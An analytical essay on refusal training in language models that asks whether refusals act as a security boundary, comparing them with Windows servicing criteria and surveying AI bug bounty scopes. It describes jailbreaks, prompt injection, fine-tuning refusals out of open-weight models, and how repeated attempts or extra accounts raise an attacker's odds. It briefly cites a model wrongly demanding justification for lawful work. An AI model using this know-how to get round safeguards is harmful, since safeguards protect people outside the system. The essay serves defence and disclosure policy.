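# Refusal training in language models as a default behaviour and as a security boundary

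## What is refusal training, and what two jobs is it asked to do?

Refusal training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline certain requests. A language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to text. Either will write a birthday poem if asked, but will normally decline to give instructions for making a nerve agent, perhaps with a reason or an offer of something safer. It may decline even if it knows the answer, because late in training developers teach it to refuse requests that it might otherwise have attempted to answer.

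Many people encounter this habit of refusing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with advisers from more than 30 countries, estimates that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. How useful the habit is, and against whom, depends a good deal on how the model learns it.

### How a model learns to refuse

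A language model consists of numbers called weights, billions or more of them in a large model, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. The program reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model refuses a request because the weights, given the text so far, made the opening words of a refusal more probable than the opening words of an answer. It has no list of forbidden subjects to look up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

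The weights start as random numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the program over trillions of tokens of text and have it guess each next token. If it gave the true next token a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, which is zero for a certain and correct guess and grows as p shrinks. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. A model cannot predict a chemistry textbook well without picking up some chemistry, but pretraining gives it no settled tendency to be helpful or to withhold anything. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with another question, as an exam paper would.

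Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training, which developers call post-training. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements in what models can do also come increasingly from these stages.

In the classic method, which uses human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The language model then answers many requests while an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the raters preferred a courteous refusal to a recipe for poison, such refusals become more likely. In 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how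 its models should behave, which it intended as guidelines for the people doing this work. It also planned to explore how far models could learn from the document directly.

Written principles can replace some of the raters' work. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own draft answers using a written document, and Anthropic then uses the revisions in training. Fortune (2026) describes the 2023 principles as a list drawn from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic replaced that list in January 2026 with a much longer constitution. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the new text in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

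A more recent approach, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, teaches the model the safety rules and trains it to reason in writing about whether a request falls under them before it replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this among techniques that help but are not a complete solution. Its reasons apply to all refusal training. No training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons its developers did not intend, then behave differently when the situation changes.

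Developers use these methods to make a certain kind of answer improbable, not to erase what the model learned in pretraining. Any knowledge of chemistry it had mostly remains.

### Refusals, blocks and kinds of access

A person who sees "I can't help with that" may be looking at the output of a program other than the model they are using. Many developers run classifiers, which are separate models that screen the user's input or the draft output and can block it. The user may not be able to tell a refusal from a block, but the difference matters for judging safety because a refusal comes from the model's own weights and a block comes from software on the developer's servers. A classifier can stop an answer that the model would have given, but it stays on the server if somebody copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. OpenAI makes the same distinction when it describes its Model Spec as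 covering the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies.

So it matters how people access a model. People send text to a hosted model and get text back only through the developer's servers, using an app or a programming interface (API) for building other software. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can monitor traffic and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta released several of its Llama models this way. Whoever downloads one runs it on hardware they choose and decides which classifiers to install, if any.

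Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. People can do this on their own machines if they have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service for hosted models, where the customer supplies the examples but never sees the weights. Either way, fine-tuning changes the same weights that refusal training adjusted.

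A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, without changing the model's weights. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of such requests. Jailbreaks exist because the probability that a model refuses depends on the text so far, and the attacker writes much of that text.

### What developers call defaults, and what they call limits

AI companies describe some of their models' refusals as defaults rather than prohibitions. OpenAI defines defaults as the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference, and separates them from a smaller group of hard rules that neither users nor developers (the business customers who build on its models) can override. In its examples, the model should generally grant a user's request for a mocking roast of himself despite a low-ranking rule against abuse, but should follow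 the hard rule and refuse if he asks for help making a bomb.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest and come only from the Spec itself. System rules also come from OpenAI, but the company can vary them, for instance by a user's age. Developers' instructions come next, then users', and each applies unless it conflicts with something higher. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

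OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that the purpose was for models to exercise good judgment where their instructions do not cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the company's "red-line principles" not altered at all. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules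 remain defaults that customers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

OpenAI decides exactly where the line falls, and has moved it. In the October revision, the company moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, but starts from a general preference for cultivated judgment over strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every case and can teach the model the wrong lesson about itself. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, may make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and users may decide matters within their own lives. But Anthropic also sets hard constraints against especially high-stakes behaviour that Claude should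 never engage in, such as helping with a biological weapons attack. Anthropic says that bright lines make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test.

Askell and colleagues argue that firm rules make most sense where errors would be very harmful, where judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last reason is a security argument, because it concerns someone trying to persuade the model to give way. Firm rules are a reasonable, though limited, defence against that person.

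A hard constraint is weaker than the word "never" suggests. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, "may not adjust" is a rule for customers, and whoever controls the training can still change what the model does. OpenAI says that root rules "cannot be overridden by system (or any other) messages", which covers only what people can type. Even that is an aim, because the ladder of authority works only as far as training has taught the model to respect it, and both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. Someone who can edit the weights can cheaply retrain the model so that it no longer follows the rule, whatever their rank on the ladder. Anthropic itself builds some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, which Askell and colleagues wrote for its mainline, general-access models.

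### The two jobs

People ask refusal training to do two jobs. The first is to handle requests from people using the product normally, such as a curious teenager, a person in crisis, or an employee who asks for something foolish. Here refusals are part of the model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when nobody has taken steps to change it. The second job is to stop someone who is determined to get harmful output. Here refusal training is asked to act as a security boundary, a computer security term for a separation between parties with different levels of trust that its maker commits to repairing after a breach.

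AI developers themselves take the second job, serving as a security boundary, seriously. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards have to work against people who deliberately seek a weapon, not just ordinary users who happen to ask a dangerous question.

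Public statements slide easily from one job to the other. Consider two sentences:

- The model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent.
- The model cannot be used to make a nerve agent.

The first sentence describes how a model behaves when people ask it something. Testers can check it by giving the model the kinds of requests people really send and measuring how often it refuses. A fair test also counts wrongful refusals, such as turning away a toxicology student or a historian of the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, because a model that declined everything would make the first sentence true but be useless. OpenAI's own example of this fault is a model that demands an ethical justification before it will help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The test suite that OpenAI released in March 2026 provides this first type of evidence. It is meant to cover as many of the Spec's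 assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples.

The second sentence means that there is no way to get the model to comply, and a refusal rate cannot establish that. Suppose a model declines 999 out of every 1,000 requests for dangerous chemistry, which is a very good rate for ordinary public use. If one person sends 1,000 requests in different wordings, and we assume for simplicity that each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A refusal that holds for one wording will often hold for similar ones, which lowers the attacker's chances, but the attacker also learns from each failure, which raises them. The attacker still needs only one success, which can then be reused and shared.

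Neither sentence implies the other. A model might decline every direct question about nerve agents and still help a chemist with a dozen innocent-looking parts of the problem. Conversely, a weak model might answer every such question but get the chemistry wrong, so nobody could make anything from its answers. The second sentence therefore needs evidence about uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do without it. A count of refusals doesn't measure uplift.

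It also needs evidence about access. For a hosted model, that means having skilled people try to break through with the time and tools a real attacker would have, though their failure would not prove that no attacker could succeed. For an open-weight model, the test must include an attacker who fine-tunes the refusals away before asking anything. OpenAI uses wording close to the second sentence in its red-line principles, stating that its models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", including the creation of biological weapons. Those principles govern the company's policies as well as the model's behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk.

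## Do refusals meet the definition of a security boundary?

Refusals do not meet Microsoft's definition of a security boundary for Windows. On a hosted model, they look more like a defense-in-depth feature, which makes attacks harder but has known limits by design. Even that label fits poorly when the model is downloaded.

Microsoft defined "security boundary" to help it decide which of the Windows flaws reported by outside researchers to repair. Warfield, of the Microsoft Security Response Center, announced the first version of the criteria for these decisions in September 2018, so that researchers and customers would know what to expect.

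### How Microsoft decides what to repair

In its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft asks two questions about a reported flaw:

1. Does the flaw violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature?
2. Is the flaw severe enough to meet the bar for a repair?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". If either answer is no, it normally leaves any fix to a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

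Microsoft names ten security boundaries in Windows, each separating the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. One is between two users of the same computer, and another is between a website and the rest of the machine. Microsoft states a goal for each boundary as something an outsider cannot do. By default, a component is not a boundary unless Microsoft has named it as one.

Microsoft's classic example of a security boundary is the one between kernel mode and user mode. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Ordinary programs, such as a word processor, run in user mode with fewer powers. The processor tracks the current mode and blocks any user-mode attempt to read the kernel's memory. To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, which checks whether the user has permission, and rewording the request does not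 change the result. If a researcher finds a way for an ordinary program to tamper with kernel memory, the answer to the first question is yes, and Microsoft intends to patch the flaw if it is severe enough.

Now suppose the researcher reports that an administrator, a user with permission to change the whole machine, can tamper with the kernel. The answer to the first question is no, because Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base, the people and components that must behave properly for everything else to be secure. Administrators can switch off security features and uninstall updates, so a patch would do little to stop them.

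### Protections without a promise of repair

Microsoft divides security features that are not boundaries into two kinds. It expects some, such as BitLocker disk encryption, to have no design limitations that would defeat their purpose, and it intends to fix flaws in these as it does in boundaries. The rest are defense-in-depth features, and Microsoft does not patch bypasses of these by default.

Address space layout randomisation is on the second list. It places a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt that memory does not know which addresses to target. The attacker may still guess right, or find another flaw that leaks an address.

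User Account Control (UAC), the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program changes the system, is on the same list. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, recounts that UAC soon proved not to be a hard boundary, because the limited user and the administrator were the same account with different privileges and shared files and settings. Microsoft downgraded UAC to a security feature and stopped prioritizing fixes for bypasses. One public collection lists 81 bypasses. Microsoft has closed some in major updates, but others still work, and malware regularly uses known ones.

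Microsoft then tried to build a replacement that would be a boundary. *Administrator protection on Windows 11* (Holdsworth, 2024) announced "a new security boundary", promised that Microsoft would fix reported bugs, and contrasted the feature with UAC. Google Project Zero found nine ways around it in preview versions, and Microsoft fixed them all. But when Microsoft began the general rollout, it stated in *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary", and gave no reason there. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) still describes a design in which nobody can tamper with an administrator's session without authorisation, which is close to how Microsoft words the goal of a boundary. So a protection can have the aim of a boundary without the status of one, because the status also requires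 its maker to commit to upholding it.

### Do refusals separate anything?

Under Microsoft's naming rule, refusals count as a security boundary only if the developer has called them one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, about a model the company released in 2026, puts them in the other category, "defense in depth". It lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of several mechanisms, none of them perfect alone. The bug bounty programme behind 0DIN's *Security boundary* is an exception, as it files jailbreaks under that heading, though at low severity.

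A developer could adopt the name tomorrow, of course. Would it be true? That depends on what separates the user's domain from the developer's.

Very little inside a language model separates the developer's written instructions from the user's message. Both arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the same weights process all of it. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only to the extent that it has been trained to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, discusses this weakness.

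The essay compares SQL injection with prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs the text as an instruction. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that a model will read, such as a line in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because a model only predicts the next token and does not handle instructions and data differently.

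David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C thinks they cannot fully fix a language model, and advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

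David C writes about injected instructions, so extending his point to refusals is an inference. Most of his reasoning carries over, since a refusal also depends on text that the attacker largely writes. Refusals have one advantage, which is that the developer has trained them into weights that the user of a hosted model cannot change, whereas an injected instruction competes with other text in the same prompt. But this protects only the weights, and the user can still change the prompt.

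Refusals are also harder to secure than instructions. Even if engineers could separate instructions from data perfectly, this would not help when a user asks for a nerve agent recipe, because the request is a genuine instruction. The model has to judge who is asking and why, and a stranger's message seldom contains reliable evidence of either.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper about models that take actions, generalises this claim. It argues that if the input does not contain a user's intent and authority, training on inputs and outputs can teach a model only surface features that tend to accompany them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat people who defend computer networks, offers some support. Users who explicitly said they were authorised did not get the expected drop in refusals. The paper is more hopeful about training, though, and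 recommends that models learn from wrongful refusals and use more of the conversation to work out what a user intends. That might well improve their judgments, but the judgments would still be based on text that the user controls. The Windows kernel, by contrast, looks up a program's permissions to decide whether it may open a file.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) observes the same gap when a model reads an attack instead of writing one. A model may refuse to write a malicious instruction yet process the identical text when an attacker sends it. Refusal rates in the paper's tests also varied widely between models. A small Llama model refused about 95% of requests to write several kinds of attack, while a larger one complied with 95% of requests for one kind and refused 97% for another. The models are old and the paper promotes its own protective framework,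 so the exact rates matter less than how much they vary. The paper concludes that safety training is "a useful heuristic, never a security boundary".

Microsoft also applies its thinking about trust to AI. Its severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with another user's privileges, without that user doing anything. If the attacker only influences what the model writes, Microsoft calls the result a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. This is consistent, since a person who gets a model to write forbidden text in his own session has not gained access to anyone else's data or privileges. But the Windows terms don't cover harm to people outside the system. A bypass that produces a nerve agent recipe can be grave even though it crosses no line between accounts, because the possible victims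 are not users of the system.

### The weight holder as administrator

Someone who holds a model's weights is in much the same position as a Windows administrator. An administrator can disable the protections on a machine, and a weight holder can fine-tune the refusals away, write any instructions they like and leave out the classifiers. Microsoft doesn't consider the Windows kernel a security boundary against administrators, and by the same reasoning, refusals aren't a security boundary against someone who holds the weights.

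Microsoft's rule about dependencies supports the same conclusion. Microsoft does not promise to repair a feature that depends on another protection it does not promise to repair. Its example is Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to protect a customer's data from a malicious administrator of the host computer. They work only if the administrator cannot compromise the kernel, which Microsoft does not guarantee. A classifier that a developer ships alongside downloadable weights has a similar weakness, because it works only if the person who downloads it chooses to run it.

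The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that make refusals look worse. An intruder on a Windows machine has to get past Microsoft's security boundaries to obtain administrator rights, whereas anyone can get the equivalent rights over an open-weight model by downloading it. The interests being protected differ too. Windows protects a computer's owner from other people, and an administrator is usually the owner or someone who works for the owner, so it is reasonable for Microsoft to let administrators lower their own defences. That reasoning doesn't extend to refusals, which are supposed to protect other people from whoever is using the model.

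The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Since October 2024, Microsoft's criteria have also covered the Secure Kernel, a small protected part of Windows that runs apart from the main kernel, and the exception for administrators does not apply to it. Designers can therefore put some parts of a system beyond an administrator's reach. Whether they could do the same for a model's weights depends on hardware and access, not on refusal training.

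### What stands behind a bypassed refusal

Microsoft can leave a defense-in-depth feature unpatched because bypassing it is usually not enough on its own to compromise a system. The attacker must also find a flaw in a security boundary or use another technique, such as tricking someone into running a malicious program. For example, an attacker who defeats address randomisation knows where things are in memory, but still needs a flaw that allows altering them.

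A refusal is different because it may be protecting the answer itself. If it fails and no other safeguard intervenes, the attacker has the text he wanted.

A hosted model can have several safeguards besides refusals. Anthropic says that Fable 5 launched with classifiers that detect harmful cybersecurity requests, and that it also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. Developers can close the accounts of people they catch misusing a model. They can also limit the capabilities available to users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model after a biology query. These happened too often, and an update in August 2026 cut them by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fallbacks resemble David C's recommendation to lower the privileges of a model with access to tools to those of whoever supplied the text. Developers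 can't remove a model's knowledge of biology for a single conversation, so they pass the conversation to a model that knows less.

None of these layers is a security boundary in Microsoft's sense. Classifiers also judge text by probability and make mistakes, so they are further defense-in-depth features. How much protection they add depends on how often the layers fail on the same messages. Suppose an attacker's message gets past the refusal one time in 100 and past the classifier one time in 100. If the failures are independent, it gets past both one time in 10,000. If every message that gets past the refusal also gets past the classifier, the classifier adds nothing and the rate stays at one in 100. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

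Closing accounts limits the number of attempts. An attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, but only about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999^10) if the developer closes his account after ten. Opening 100 accounts would restore the 63% chance, so the strength of this layer depends on how well the developer checks who its customers are.

Whether a model counts as jailbroken can depend on which layer of protection people mean, as a dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and said he had extracted useful information on subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s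 Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said simply that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic's distinction is reasonable for a system with several layers, because a model that fails to refuse has not necessarily given anyone a dangerous capability. But the distinction also favours Anthropic, because the company decides what counts as a core safeguard.

Once a model has been downloaded, the developer controls no other protection besides the refusal. The developer can't close the user's account or monitor traffic, and the user can choose not to run a classifier. A would-be poisoner still needs materials and laboratory skill, and the model may be wrong about the chemistry. These obstacles can matter more than any refusal, but they would exist even if the developer hadn't trained the model to refuse. Microsoft tolerates a bypass because another protection still has to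 fail, but here the developer has no other protection.

### If security is only a matter of cost

Many security specialists would object that no boundary is absolute. Attackers do break into the Windows kernel, which is why Microsoft needs a policy for patching it. Cryptographers measure protection purely by the work needed to break it. Guessing a 128-bit key takes about 2^127 attempts on average, and each further bit doubles that number. On this view, a boundary is a protection that takes more work to breach than most attackers can put in. A refusal that took a skilled team a year to bypass would then differ from a boundary only in degree.

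AI developers have begun to treat jailbreaks in this graded way. In June 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it is preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. As Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains, the scale rates jailbreaks by how far they extend what an attacker could already do, how many tasks they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others can find them. It is modelled on the scoring system that security teams have long used for software flaws. Resilient Cyber welcomes the idea but warns that a score leaves out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's systems than in a customer service chatbot.

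Imperfection alone does not disqualify refusals as a security boundary. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. That rules out perfect refusals, but Microsoft doesn't require its own security boundaries to be perfect either, and promises to repair them.

The argument from attacker effort runs into trouble over repair, because the effort each attacker needs depends on how many people can share a bypass. Suppose a bypass takes effort D to discover and effort a to use. If n people share the discovery, the average effort per person is D/n + a. A high D deters attackers only while n is small, and a repair keeps n small by making the bypass stop working.

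The developer of a hosted model can make such a repair for every user at once. After Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to Resilient Cyber, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a less complete fix than a parameterised query, since a different technique may still work, but it makes a bypass harder again. For hosted models, the difference between a refusal backed by good layers of defence and a security boundary may therefore be one of degree, which testers can measure by how long a bypass takes.

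Developers cannot patch weights that people have already downloaded. Windows users install patches because the patches protect them, but the person who would have to install a repaired refusal is the person it is meant to stop, and he can keep the old file. Once somebody publishes a copy with the refusals removed, n can grow without limit, and using the bypass takes little more effort than downloading the copy.

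## Do developers treat a bypassed refusal as a vulnerability?

Developers mostly do not treat a bypassed refusal as a vulnerability, although OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for a few dangerous subjects. The best evidence is in the rules of their bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws privately so that the company can fix them before anyone exploits them. Each bounty has a scope, which lists the kinds of flaw the company will consider. A company that regarded its refusals as a security boundary would probably put bypasses in scope and fix them, as Microsoft intends to do for serious flaws in its Windows security boundaries.

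### What the bounties cover

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without counting as security vulnerabilities. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) excludes jailbreaks, so a customer who talks the model out of a refusal normally does not qualify for a reward. The program does accept reports of ways to evade an account ban. It also accepts reports of prompt injection attacks that hijack an agent (a model that acts for its user, for instance by browsing the web), provided the attack works at least 50% of the time.

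OpenAI allows case-by-case exceptions when a flaw offers a direct path to user harm and has "discrete remediation steps". This suggests that it objects to treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities partly because there is often no single thing to repair.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high, because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. OpenAI applies the threshold to hijacked agents, but a similar objection applies there, because a prompt injection that works 5% of the time would still hijack about 50 of every 1,000 agents that read it. The post also reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average payout of $250, the minimum. It considers the most likely reason to be that the systems are already fairly robust, but OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it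 turns down.

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, through private programmes. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical test questions. Applications were open for three weeks. In July 2026 the company announced an ongoing programme in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

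Anthropic divides the work similarly. In the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, it excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, and asks people to email them to a separate address. But it also pays for universal jailbreaks in high-risk domains, offering up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. The maximum was $35,000 by 2026, according to the Forum post. When the 2024 scheme began, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that many bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly recognised every deployed model as "jailbreakable to some extent".

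In mid-2026 Anthropic added a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two researchers who test models' safeguards, observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the programme pays nothing but lets anyone submit a finding without an NDA.

Google makes no such exceptions. It left jailbreaks out of the AI bounty it launched in October 2025 and told researchers, according to SecurityWeek, that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that make its AI take rogue actions or leak a user's data. Google had already explained its reasoning in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Under those rules, a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, but a risk of abuse is often inherent in a useful feature, so the company should limit exploitation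 at scale and leave the feature on.

Under Microsoft's rules in December 2024, payment for reporting a flaw in its Copilot assistant depended on who was affected. Microsoft paid $4,000 to $30,000 for serious flaws, but normally nothing for a prompt injection whose output "is shown only to the attacker", as is the case with most chatbot jailbreaks.

### The policies of 264 vendors

Smaller companies mostly say less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

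Piao and colleagues then counted how often those policies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope. Two of them coded the same 100 passages separately to check their method, and agreed closely. These are some of the counts:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
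| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept a flaw as a vulnerability when it breaches an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, but they are much less willing to do so when the flaw is that the model writes something it shouldn't. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. OpenAI wrote that problems with model security were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues observe that nobody expects the maker of a spell checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of abusive text. On that view, AI is new in how much harm people expect its maker to prevent.

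In the study, 46 vendors explain how to report AI flaws, 115 do not mention them, and 103 reject such reports or have no reporting channel. Vendors that do not mention AI flaws may still fix them. The coding company Cursor, whose policy never mentioned AI, had patched a prompt injection flaw. The jailbreak counts come from only eleven mentions, in policies collected by August 2025, and the researchers could not measure private bounties, through which OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their jailbreak payments.

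### Does severity decide what gets repaired?

OpenAI and Anthropic treat most refusals as a matter of product quality and defend only a few against attack. Even for those few, they mainly defend the whole system rather than the model's refusal alone. Anthropic's 2025 bounty tested its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a winning prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5 had to succeed without triggering moderation. A researcher who bypassed only the model's own refusal would not have won the main prize.

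The repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 also suggests that danger alone does not determine what companies defend. After the US government learned of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found, it imposed export controls on the model and on Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Its tests then showed that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but it trained a new classifier to block it, and the government lifted the export controls on both models within 18 days.

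Anthropic's draft severity scale would probably have put that bypass at or near the bottom. A jailbreak that gets past a refusal but gives an attacker no new capability automatically gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. A jailbreak that finds it today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. An ordinary flaw in a program's access controls, by contrast, is still a vulnerability even if rival programs have the same flaw.

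Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains more than severity does. They note that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cybersecurity, where the government intervened, and a closed one for CBRN weapons. Outside pressure plausibly explains that difference, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks nearly two years before the export controls. The danger of the subjects Anthropic chose seems to explain that better.

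### The case for treating bypasses more like vulnerabilities

In September 2025, Britain's NCSC and its AI Security Institute cautiously supported bounties and disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses. Writing in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the institute hoped that such programmes would help keep safeguards effective after release, much as disclosure does for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They wanted developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to reproduce. They also warned that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

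When a bypass works on several companies' models, there is good reason to coordinate the response. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that has coordinated fixes among software vendors since 1988, published a note on two such jailbreaks. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other worked on seven, with almost identical wording each time. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) rates them as low in severity on their own, but treats their success across so many services as a sign of systemic weakness.

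The center contacted seven vendors, but the note includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was an architectural vulnerability. The note also mentions statements and service changes by various unnamed vendors.

Barton-Cooper reports a worse experience with xAI, now SpaceXAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a record of known risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence. If so, a company's silence is poor evidence that it thinks a bypass is unimportant.

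Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the problem is reporting. Anthropic's NDA for its jailbreak bounty forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and it is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Developers also grade the findings themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though admitting to a serious jailbreak would embarrass them.

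Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to run bounties all year, publish their grading criteria, share data on jailbreaks with one another, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Later, an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center would receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Researchers from several US universities took a first step in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both have direct experience of the current system and an interest in better treatment for testers.

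### Why a bypass is harder to handle than a software flaw

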